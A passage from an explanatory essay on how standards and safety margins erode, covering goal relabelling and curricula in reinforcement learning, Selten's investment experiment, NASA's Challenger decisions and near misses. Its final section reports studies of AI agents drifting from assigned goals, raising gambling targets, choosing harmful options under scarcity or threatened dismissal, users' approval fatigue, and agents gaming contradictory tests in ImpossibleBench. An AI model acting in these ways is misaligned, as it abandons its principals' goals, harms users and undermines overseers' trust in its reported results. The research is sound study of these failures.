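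In one test, the agent had to turn one random row of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm managed rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. There are about 10<sup>15</sup> rows of 50 bits, so the agent would almost never reach the target row by chance. In three tasks with a simulated robot arm, another standard algorithm solved none without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it.

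Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to its target. The arm then solved none of the tasks, even with relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, probably because clumsy contact could move the box the wrong way and lower the reward. The arm learned better with a plain threshold, although a more carefully designed reward might have worked.

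### Why relabelling does not lower the standard

Relabelling records a failed attempt as a success at a different goal, but keeps the same tolerance for success. Suppose a puck has to stop within 20 cm of a mark and stops 60 cm beyond it. The agent stores a failure to reach the mark and a success at reaching a point 60 cm further on, both with a tolerance of 20 cm. An agent that lowered its standards would instead widen the tolerance to 60 cm and accept the same shot next time. With relabelling, the next goal is still the mark and the same shot would fail again, but the policy has learned more about how far a hit of that strength sends the puck.

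A letting agent could do the same by noting which streets have flats of 30 square metres while still looking for one of 50.

Relabelling can still draw training away from the goals that matter. The arm did best with four or eight relabelled copies of each step, where the new goals were positions that the object reached later in the same attempt. With four copies, a fifth of the records keep the requested goal. Performance fell with more than eight because too few records then concerned the requested goals. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) adds that if the requested goals are far from the starting point, exploration may never get near them, and the policy then learns to reach only goals that were not requested. Developers should therefore measure progress only by attempts at requested goals, since step 3 picks goals that the attempt has already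 reached.

### Choosing what to practise

An agent with thousands of possible goals can waste most of its training on goals that are far too hard or that it has already mastered. Goal GAN, the method of Florensa and colleagues, concentrates training on goals of intermediate difficulty, which the current policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. A neural network generates goals, the policy trains on them, and the program checks which goals had success rates within those bounds. The network then learns to generate more goals like them. A third of the practice goals come from earlier rounds, so that the policy does not forget how to reach them.

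The goals get harder as the policy improves. Suppose a robot's chance of reaching a point falls evenly from 100% at its starting place to zero 10 metres away. The bounds select goals between 1 and 9 metres away. If the robot's range doubles to 20 metres, they select goals between 2 and 18 metres away. The same rule also adapts goals downward. If a damaged leg cut the range back to 10 metres, the goals would become easier again, but the tolerance for reaching each one would stay the same.

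In a maze with several paths, the share of goals that a simulated agent could reach rose from about 1% in the first round to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth. The designers had fixed the lower and upper bounds on a goal's success rate. But the program usually estimated that rate from at most four attempts, so any lower bound between 0 and 25% and any upper bound between 75% and 100% gave the same result. In practice, the rule kept a goal if the policy had both succeeded and failed at it. With four attempts, a goal that the policy reaches half the time has an 88% chance of being kept, and one that it reaches 5% of the time has a 19% chance.

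Other methods choose goals by learning progress, which *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) defines as the absolute change in performance on a goal over a period of training. The table compares the two rules for a walking robot.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Between 10% and 90%? | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 1 metre | 95% | 95% | no | 0 |
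| Walk 4 metres | 30% | 50% | yes | 0.20 |
| Walk 9 metres | 0% | 0% | no | 0 |
| Climb a step | 95% | 70% | yes | 0.25 |
| Guess a coin toss | 50% | 50% | yes | 0 |

If the robot chose goals by learning progress, it would practise climbing the step, because it is forgetting how to do it. If it chose goals of intermediate difficulty, it would keep guessing coin tosses forever, since it would always be right about half the time. Florensa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that some policy can reliably reach every reachable goal. In their walking tasks, the two rules led to very similar learning, though measuring progress took more attempts.

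Developers now train language models in a similar way. A proposer model writes problems, and a solver model attempts each one several times. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) discards problems that the solver gets right in all eight attempts or in none, because the solver learns nothing from them when the baseline is the group average. When the proposer was not trained, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.1% on one measure and from 90.3% to 84.3% on another.

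Researchers have not settled how hard the problems should be. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common rule that rewards the proposer with 1 minus the share of correct answers, provided the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one solved four times. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a rule that favors the easier of these two problems, with a reward of 1 for it and 0.25 for the harder one. Final accuracy fell by 2%, although another system had used the rule successfully.

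### Language-model agents that choose their own goals

When the goals are sentences, there may be too many to measure progress on each one separately. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model with 248 million parameters to estimate its own progress. To grow a lion in Little-Zoo, the text world they used, the agent must water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to a lion cub, which takes at least ten actions. Of the 25,000 goals in the main test, 80% were impossible, for instance because the scene contained no water, and about 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

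In MAGELLAN, a second copy of the model reads each goal and estimates the agent's chance of success. The more this estimate differs from one made by an earlier version of that copy, the more likely the agent is to practise the goal. Because the estimator learns which goals are alike, practising one goal also updates its estimates for similar goals. On goals the agent had never practised, the estimator's average error was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

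After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a 90% success rate in all four categories of possible goals. A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster. Late in training, both methods still chose goals at random 20% of the time. MAGELLAN's random choices were among all goals, so about 16% of its episodes went to impossible ones. The expert method chose at random among five groups, only one of them impossible, so random choices sent about 4% of its episodes to impossible goals. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from this small model and controlled world to real settings.

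*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) extends learning progress by also considering which goals seem feasible and what each would make possible later. In Little-Zoo, progress with plants would then count for more, because growing animals depends on it.

In these systems, a fixed rule turns the estimates into choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how five language models and 175 people choose their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, the player picked one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, which had either two or four ingredients. A surprise test on all six potions followed.

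People chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 61% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose them more often than people did, and repeated the same potion more often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 brewed more potions correctly than people while they could choose, but their results dropped sharply in the test. A player who learns one recipe and repeats it can succeed in nearly every round without learning the other five. This is a mild case of an agent that becomes satisfied by lowering its goals, although the players weren't told to learn every recipe. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost perfectly in the test, so models don't always choose this way. Results from the later GPT-5.4, which played the same interactive version as the people, did not change the overall conclusions.

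In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents even more freedom. Thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored but set no task. The agents invented games, set themselves records to beat and kept notes, which were all they carried over from one hour to the next.

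Each agent then had an hour to work on each of four assigned goals. Eight of the 13 built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two of 13 newcomers. They also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. They were no better at building a single tall tower.

The agents also decided for themselves what counted as success. One claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, noticed that the cycles had been too quick for real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter criteria. Another accidentally threw the ring into the sea and turned to "something achievable and meaningful", a heart made of blocks.

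Mistaken or missing notes could limit what an agent achieved. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted the note. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform, never stood on one, and drew figures on the ground in 25 sessions in a row. Like the agent stuck on the option that yielded 7, it got no results showing that more was possible.

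### What the designer still decides

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) observes that agents of this kind only appear to choose their goals freely, because their implementation limits the choice. Designers define the space of possible goals, the test for success and usually the rule for selecting a goal. If every goal is a position to reach, a robot can learn to go further but will never choose to practise walking quietly. A wider goal space allows more discoveries but also more accidents, so Cloos and colleagues recommend restricting free play to monitored, contained settings.

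A poor success test can raise the difficulty of a task before the agent has learned the skill. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to lift one leg. The program made the movement larger whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. The error passed this test at every check, so the program enlarged the movement seven times, even though the robot kept both feet on the ground and its hip missed the intended angle by 59 degrees. A miss of that size in one joint for 30% of the motion adds less than 2 degrees to the average. Bora recommends testing the worst joint, checking that the foot leaves the ground and recording how often the test blocks an increase. The evidence comes from a single training run, but the arithmetic holds for any test that averages this way.

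Bora's project also set a level that was probably out of reach. It required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but in the model movement at half size, the foot was in the air for only about 30%. In another case, a level fell without anyone deciding to lower it. The robot had worked up to walking at 1.7 metres per second, but the next stage of training restarted at 1.0 because the program had saved the policy and not the level.

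A model that proposes goals can learn to satisfy whatever filter the designer puts on them. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the share of proposed tasks that passed a rule-based filter rose from about 45% to 80% during training. The filter checked, among other things, for a complete description and a list of subtasks without repetition, so the rise alone does not show that the tasks became more useful.

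The selection rule can give too little practice to the skill that the principal cares about most. Suppose a robot stops for people in 95% of trials and is no longer improving. Its success rate is above Goal GAN's upper bound and its learning progress is zero, so under either rule the robot would largely stop practising this skill, although one failure in twenty could be unacceptable. A designer can reserve some practice for such a goal. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* reserves 4 of every 64 practice choices for the target goal in its experiments with a single target goal.

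## What happens to safety margins when disasters are rare

If a robot fails to stop for people in one trial out of twenty, its designers can count the failures. Many dangers are far rarer, and an agent can work for years without meeting them. Precautions against them, such as spare cash or long maintenance breaks, tie up money or time in every period but help only in the few when something goes badly wrong. If the agent judges its precautions by recent results, cutting them usually looks like an improvement.

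Suppose a ferry company shortens its maintenance breaks. This saves €5,000 a month but raises the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 2% a month, and an accident costs €1 million. The expected cost of accidents rises by €10,000 a month, which is more than the cut saves. But in every month without an accident, the company is €5,000 better off. The chance of thirty months without an accident is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%. If many companies made the same cut, more than half would save €150,000 over thirty months without having an accident.

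The accident record wouldn't correct them, because 74% of companies that kept the long breaks would also have had no accident. As after the bad month, a moving aspiration level also makes the cut harder to reverse. Once the company's profit aspiration has risen by the extra €5,000, long breaks no longer meet it. The ferry company meets all its targets until the accident, whereas the salesperson with the eroding sales target at least missed it every week.

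Psychologists have found a similar pattern in simple gambles. People who learn the odds by trying the gambles tend to give rare outcomes too little weight in their choices, while people who read the odds tend to give them too much.

### An investment experiment with rare crises

Selten studied how people handle such risks in the same investment experiment that tested the three rules of aspiration adaptation theory. Each of 136 economics students ran a simulated financial institution for up to sixty periods, starting with equity of 100. In every period they could borrow at 3.5% interest, hold cash and invest in two types of project. Type A projects paid 11% and type B projects paid 25%, unless the projects defaulted.

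In normal periods, an average of 6% of A and 14% of B defaulted. In a crisis, the averages rose to 19.6% and 61%. An institution that lost more than its equity was insolvent, and the game ended for that student. Pay depended on total profit, and an insolvent student kept only a quarter of it. The table applies the average default rates to five possible plans.

| Borrowed | Invested | Profit in a normal period | Result in a crisis |
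|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 in A | 4.3 | −10.8 |
| 0 | 100 in B | 7.5 | −51.3 |
| 50 | 150 in B | 9.5 | −78.6 |
| 150 | 250 in B | 13.5 | −133.4 |
| 300 | 400 in B | 19.5 | −215.5 |

Each plan earns more than the one before it in normal periods, but an average crisis bankrupts anyone using either of the last two. A student who borrowed 150 throughout and faced a crisis in period 30 would finish with about 65 points. One who borrowed 50 would have about 197 at that point and could continue.

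The students knew that they would very probably face at least one crisis and that crises were spread about evenly over the sixty periods. They could learn the normal default rates from experience, but nothing about the rates in a crisis until one came. In Selten's design, the chance of a first crisis was zero for four periods and then rose from 2.6% in period 5 to 7.7% in period 60. On average, about 41% of students would therefore see no crisis in the first thirty periods. Students had reason to be more cautious after a long spell without a crisis, because one was still almost certain to come and fewer periods remained.

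Half the students entered their balance-sheet figures directly. The other 68 chose goals and set aspiration levels for them, such as the highest default rates their institution should be able to survive. Selten measured a student's exposure to risk by the expected result if a crisis struck in that period. Up to the first crisis, exposure rose more strongly among the students who entered figures directly (p = 0.004, one-sided test). Their average exposure kept growing until near the end of the game, while the average for students with goals stayed roughly level.

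In his 2011 lecture, Selten explained that people who learn intuitively take more risk while nothing goes wrong, without realising that they have learned nothing about crises. If they have to name a default rate they want to survive, they notice that they still have no information about it.

The steadier exposure did not prevent ruin.

| | Figures entered directly | Goals and aspiration levels |
|---|---|---|
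| Students | 68 | 68 |
| Became insolvent | 44% | 51% |
| Average points, solvent students | 258.2 | 347.6 |
| Average points, all students | 167.8 | 188.6 |

The difference in insolvency was not statistically significant. Solvent students earned significantly more with goals, but this comparison leaves out the half of the group that became insolvent. Across all students, the advantage shrinks to 12%, and Selten reports no significance test for it because the standard tests did not apply.

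An aspiration level for safety can stay steady and still be too low. A student who wanted to survive a default rate of 50% on type B, more than three times the normal rate, could have borrowed 150 and put everything into B. The average crisis, with a default rate of 61%, would then have bankrupted the institution. Some students may not have had a safety goal. At some point in the game, 19 students set a goal for profit alone, which protects the institution only if they calculated that profit for high default rates.

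Most of the students' adjustments fitted the theory, and solvent students followed its rules more closely than insolvent ones (p = 0.007). Students who followed the rules more closely also tended to earn more, though the correlation was only 0.24. Following the rules may have helped, but careful people may be more likely both to adjust one level at a time and to avoid ruin. Insolvent students also had fewer periods to get used to the procedure.

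### Making safety a required goal

In a follow-up experiment, *Designing for Deliberative Goal-Based Decision Making in Environments with Rare Adverse Events* (2016), participants could no longer leave safety out. In every period they had to set three targets:

1. the minimum profit in a normal period
2. the minimum result in a crisis, which could be a loss
3. the largest increase in default rates to plan for, such as a doubling or tripling

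Software checked whether the targets could all be met together and calculated the investments. Participants could move to the next period only when they could not improve any target without lowering another. If a plan was safer than they had asked for, they therefore had to decide whether to use the slack for profit or for safety. A control group entered the investment amounts directly.

The three targets improved performance and weakened the tendency to take more risk over time, though perhaps without removing it. Aspiration adaptation theory had predicted a stable balance between profit and safety, and so had the psychological principle that people think less about a goal once they have reached it, which leaves more attention for the remaining goals.

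This experiment also rules out the possibility that exposure rose because people were learning the normal default rates. In Selten's earlier version, students had to discover those rates for themselves. Someone who had feared that 20% of type B would default, which would wipe out its profit, could sensibly invest more after finding that the rate was about 14%. In the follow-up, everyone knew the normal rates from the start, so they could learn almost nothing more from quiet periods.

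The third target is the weak point of the design, because it depends on participants' guesses about how bad a crisis would be. Suppose someone plans for default rates to triple and limits the loss in a crisis to 95. The most profitable plan that meets these targets is to borrow about 218 and invest everything in B, for a normal profit of 16.2. If the rates quadruple instead, the loss is about 151 and the institution fails.

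### Watching what others risk

Other people's results can also influence how much risk someone takes. In a very similar task, Hohnisch, Pittnauer and colleagues (2014), in *Gender differences in decisions under profound uncertainty*, let some participants see the business figures of two others. The decisions of those participants became more alike. Men took significantly more risk than women without this information, but the difference disappeared after the first few periods when they had it.

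Participants' decisions can be similar without being safer. Before the first crisis, a participant who borrows 150 earns 13.5 per period and one who borrows 50 earns 9.5, so the one taking more risk looks more skilful. If both use the group's average profit as their aspiration level, as the firms in Dixon's markets do, the cautious participant falls short and has a reason to abandon a plan that would have survived the crisis.

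*Effects of Social Information on Risk Taking and Performance* (2023) tested whether the effect of seeing other people's decisions depends on who those people are. Participants in two groups could see the decisions that two other people made in each period. In one group, these two people had solved the same problem earlier. In the other, the participants could interact with them, so each could respond to what the others did. A control group saw no one else's decisions. Seeing the decisions gave participants no new facts about the problem.

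Participants who watched people from an earlier session did better than the control group. Those who watched people they could interact with took more risk and did worse than those who watched the earlier players. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that other people's choices can help someone understand a problem but can also tempt them to compete. The prediction was about the difference between the two groups of watchers, so the result does not show that watching people one can interact with is worse than watching nobody.

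### Normalisation of deviance at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to close the joint, and NASA engineers had found eroded O-rings on earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a gradual series of decisions that each seemed reasonable to the people who made them, and she rejects the view that managers knowingly broke the rules.

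When engineers found damage, they acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. They compared new damage with what earlier reviews had accepted, so the limit on acceptable damage could move a little each time. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* says that the secondary O-ring kept holding and that NASA waived its requirements for the seals. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The total change was drift because nobody decided on it, although every waiver was an official decision.

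Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the warnings did not alarm the engineers at the time. Flights with less damage or none often followed flights with damage, which persuaded the engineers that their repair had worked. Some damage exceeded the accepted limits, but the circumstances were so unusual that the engineers did not expect them to recur. Other damage occurred so often that it came to seem normal. Each safe return strengthened their belief that the problem was not a threat.

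Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if each flight had a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

NASA always stopped flying to repair a clearly dangerous fault, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Its standards slipped where the evidence was ambiguous and a thorough investigation would have delayed launches, on which the agency's funding partly depended. Senior reviewers could have stopped this, but they relied on information from the same project groups that had judged the damage acceptable. NASA had also cut its safety staff while increasing the number of flights.

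Vaughan's account shows in detail how a margin can shrink, but not how often this ends in disaster, because she studied the organisation after an accident. Other organisations may have accepted similar faults for decades without harm. Studies of whole industries are better suited to finding out how often disaster follows, since they can include firms that stayed safe. Baum and Dahlin (2007) took this approach to railways, relating how they learn from train wrecks to their performance against aspiration levels, and Gaba and Greve (2019) looked at how airlines weigh safety against profit.

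### When a near miss counts as a success

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. Suppose the ferry company has a near miss in 10% of months when maintenance breaks are long and in 20% when they are short. Over thirty months, it can expect three near misses with long breaks and six with short ones. With short breaks, it has about a 0.1% chance of having no near misses in that time and a 55% chance of having no accident.

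The company benefits only if it treats near misses as warnings. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers tend to count near misses as successes and therefore feel safer. The paper distinguishes the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. After a near miss, a manager may accept that the probability of an accident is still 2% a month and yet worry about it less.

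To test this, Dillon and Tinsley had students run a simulated operation day by day. The students had estimates of the risk of wheel damage, and their payoffs depended on their decisions. In the second experiment, all the students received data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, so any difference between the groups came from that paragraph.

People can also learn the opposite lesson from a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. For example, after a hurricane narrowly misses a town, one resident may conclude that their house is safe, and another that it survived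 only because the storm turned.

Whether people see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability or of resilience depends partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a near miss in a disaster scenario.

According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a study by Peter Madsen and colleagues found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised a project's significance, and when they put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. An organisation under pressure to save money may therefore miss warnings while it is cutting its safety margins.

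### Telling learning from erosion

Disasters can also raise standards. After Challenger, NASA began recording every anomaly to track problems over time, admitted engineers to all levels of its launch reviews and gave astronauts a part in the final decision to fly. It also reviewed its list of critical parts and redesigned some of them. But the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the improvements. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from foam that broke off during launch. Vaughan found that the organisational causes were largely the same as those of the Challenger disaster 17 years earlier.

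Reducing a safety margin is sometimes justified. Suppose the ferry company had thought that, with its long breaks, the risk of an accident was equally likely to be 5% or 1% a month. The chance of thirty months without an accident is 21% at the higher risk and 74% at the lower one, so after such a run the company should put the probability of the lower risk at about 78%. If it chose such long breaks mainly because it feared the higher risk, it now has good grounds for shortening them a little.

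The same thirty months provide much weaker evidence when the possible risks are closer together. If the two possibilities had been 2% and 1% a month, the probability of the lower one would rise only from 50% to 58%. To reject a monthly risk of 2% at the usual 95% confidence level, the company would need 149 months without an accident, or more than twelve years. A company that cuts its safety margin after every quiet year is therefore cutting much faster than the evidence justifies.

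An accident-free record also applies only to the conditions in which it arose. Years without an accident under long breaks are evidence about the safety of long breaks, and the company has to start counting again each time it shortens them. Challenger's last launch took place in unusually cold weather. Engineers had warned about the cold, but as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, they had too little data to persuade managers that the launch was unsafe. The managers could instead have asked for data showing that it was safe, and earlier flights had provided little such data for weather that cold.

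One can therefore judge whether a falling margin reflects learning by asking what the agent has found out about the danger itself. A company can learn about an engine's condition from an inspection that finds no wear after a year, but it learns little from another month without a breakdown. In Selten's experiment, students who raised their exposure before the first crisis had learned nothing about how severe a crisis would be, so their increase up to that point could not have been learning. A student who saw 61% of type B default in a first crisis would have had a relevant figure for deciding whether to borrow less or more afterwards.

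It also helps to check whether the safety margin responds to bad news as readily as to good news. If the ferry company shortens its breaks after ten quiet months but doesn't lengthen them after three near misses, its margin can only shrink, whatever the true risk. The company could guard against this by writing down in advance which inspection results would justify a shorter break and how many near misses would require a longer one.

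## Shifting standards in AI agents and in the people who judge them

The ferry company can write down its standard before it sees the evidence. People who judge the output of AI systems often can't, because they need to see some results before they know what to demand, and their standard may change as they work. An agent's own standard may also change during a long task, or the agent may keep its standard and tamper with the test. Few studies record the standard itself before and after a change, and most record only behaviour, which can change for other reasons.

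### Revising the criteria while grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners grade a language model that extracted names from tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for a program to apply to the rest. Two of them at first rejected any output containing an item that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

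These two cases are direct evidence of a falling aspiration level, because in each the same person applied the same criterion at one threshold and then at a lower one. Shankar and colleagues call the wider pattern criteria drift. It also includes adding criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, which makes the standard stricter. Five of the nine participants did both. One of the two who relaxed the rule also marked outputs as bad without believing they were, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

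Relaxing the rule may have been right if the user could accept a few stray words, but the new rule may allow more of them than the user intended. It passes an output with six proper nouns out of ten as well as one with nine. A developer who relaxed the rule to allow outputs with nine might not notice when a cheaper model started producing outputs with six.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, since they were fitting the criteria to the outputs in front of them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about its own participants and suggests they may have been updating their beliefs in response to new evidence. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) still describes users who discover and revise criteria as they work with outputs. But a study of nine people doing one task can't show how often criteria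 loosen rather than tighten.

Using a language model as the grader doesn't guarantee a steady standard either. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitates a silent update to a grading model by instructing it to give the lower score whenever an answer falls between two. If the pass mark is 4, an answer on the border between 3 and 4 then fails, although neither the answer nor the pass mark has changed. An update that made the grader more lenient could hide a real decline in quality.

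### Approving more and looking less

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from checking every step to stepping in when something went wrong.

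Their trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A user who has seen 300 harmless commands in a row can also be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred is harmful. That is reassuring if the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon, but much less so if one command could wipe a live database. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would bias the comparison between new and experienced users.

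Later data are harder to explain as justified trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

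This fall probably reflects declining attention more than a lower standard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Someone who doesn't read a command isn't applying any standard to it. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and those who reached the fiftieth request may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

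The standing permissions that users give agents are closer to drift. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking for permission, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Each rule is a decision, but a user who adds one every few weeks may never consider what the rules allow together.

Anthropic used the experiment to support a new default, in which an automated classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and this rate did not fall as sessions got longer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. The most persistent attempts can therefore end up being judged by the user, who is the weaker reviewer, although a person may look more closely after a string of blocks.

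### Goal drift in long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as low carbon emissions. The agent then received news stories and emails that encouraged it to pursue a competing goal, profit, but did not order it to switch. Every share served one goal or the other. The drift score is the fraction of the budget that the agent put into shares serving its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the fraction under pressure. An agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

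When the instructions only stated the goal, scores after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Telling the agents to ignore everything except their goal removed most of this drift. In a harder test, the agents first pursued profit for up to 64 rounds and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones.

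To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

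These results only suggest a moving standard. An aspiration level falls because outcomes disappoint, whereas an agent copying its past behaviour would continue to do so even if it had met its goal every time. The score also measures which goal the agent pursues, not how low emissions must be before the agent counts them as good enough.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, almost none drifted in 30 rounds. Each model then took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal across versions of this test. In one version, most models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

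Part of the problem was unclear wording. GPT-5 mini recovered fully once the instructions said that existing holdings counted towards the budget. But an agent that takes over another's work may also treat the record as a guide to what is acceptable, much as NASA engineers judged new damage by what earlier reviews had accepted.

Long runs can also fail without a gradual decline. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. Compressing an agent's history to save space can also erase its constraints, according to the survey. A minimum standard could be lost this way if it exists only in the instructions, but not if a separate program enforces it.

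There is no agreed test for telling such failures from sensible adjustment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence with one that pursues a mistaken reading of its orders, though an outside observer would see both move away from the original plan.

### Targets that rise during play

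The most direct measurement of a threshold inside an agent comes from gambling games. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly had six language models choose between leaving with their money and taking one of three gambles, all of which lose money on average. Some prompts asked the model to set its own profit target.

| | No request to set a target | Model sets its own target |
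|---|---|---|
| Target raised during play | 11–17% of games | 48–50% of games |
| Bankruptcy | 19% | 36% |

Counting only targets that the model stated outright, the share of games with a raised target increases from about zero to between 25% and 37%. The model's aspiration level drifts upwards, so a target meant to limit its play keeps it playing.

The same study uses a slot machine to show the harm this can do. The machine pays three times the stake with 30% probability, so each bet loses 10% on average. A player who starts with $100, bets $10 each time and stops only on reaching $150 goes bankrupt 53% of the time. A player who raises the target to $200 on reaching $150 goes bankrupt about 74% of the time.

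Raised targets may not explain all the extra bankruptcies, because models that set targets also chose the most variable gamble more often. In another experiment, LLaMA 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of slot-machine games when it had to keep its first stake, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake every round. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

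### Risk-taking when resources run low

An agent can start taking more risk even if its standard stays the same. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, illustrate this with an assistant whose user has limited patience. Each answer raises or lowers the user's satisfaction, and the conversation ends if it reaches zero. Suppose the user has 10 points of satisfaction left and there is time for one more answer.

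| Answer | Possible results | Average result | Average as the agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent has only 10 points left to lose, so it counts both −20 and −100 as −10 and picks the very detailed answer. The user bears the rest of the loss. In the last round, the agent prefers the very detailed answer when fewer than 50 points remain and the moderate one when more remain. With many rounds still to come, the prospect of losing future rewards can instead make it more cautious.

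The agent has the same aim throughout and no aspiration level. It gambles as funds run out because it does not count the full loss, and an agent that did would choose the moderate answer. A principal who sees the gambling would therefore be wrong to conclude that the agent's standards have slipped, and a floor on its aspirations would not address the cause.

Experiments with language models have found abrupt changes in behaviour under scarcity. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents based on Qwen 2.5 72B took small, equal shares from a common battery until it was empty, then all switched to an option the study classes as unethical. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports attack rates above 80% under extreme scarcity, but only among larger models. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent managing a company's financial files could turn to risky behaviour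 when threatened with dismissal after repeated losses.

This behaviour alone doesn't show that the agent's threshold moved, because an agent that had always followed the rule "share while there is enough" would act the same way when the battery ran out.

### Passing by changing the test

Coding agents usually check their work with tests, short programs that compare the code's output with the expected result. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered such tests to contradict the written task. If the correct answer was 4, for example, a test might require 5. The instructions gave the written task priority over the tests, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions.

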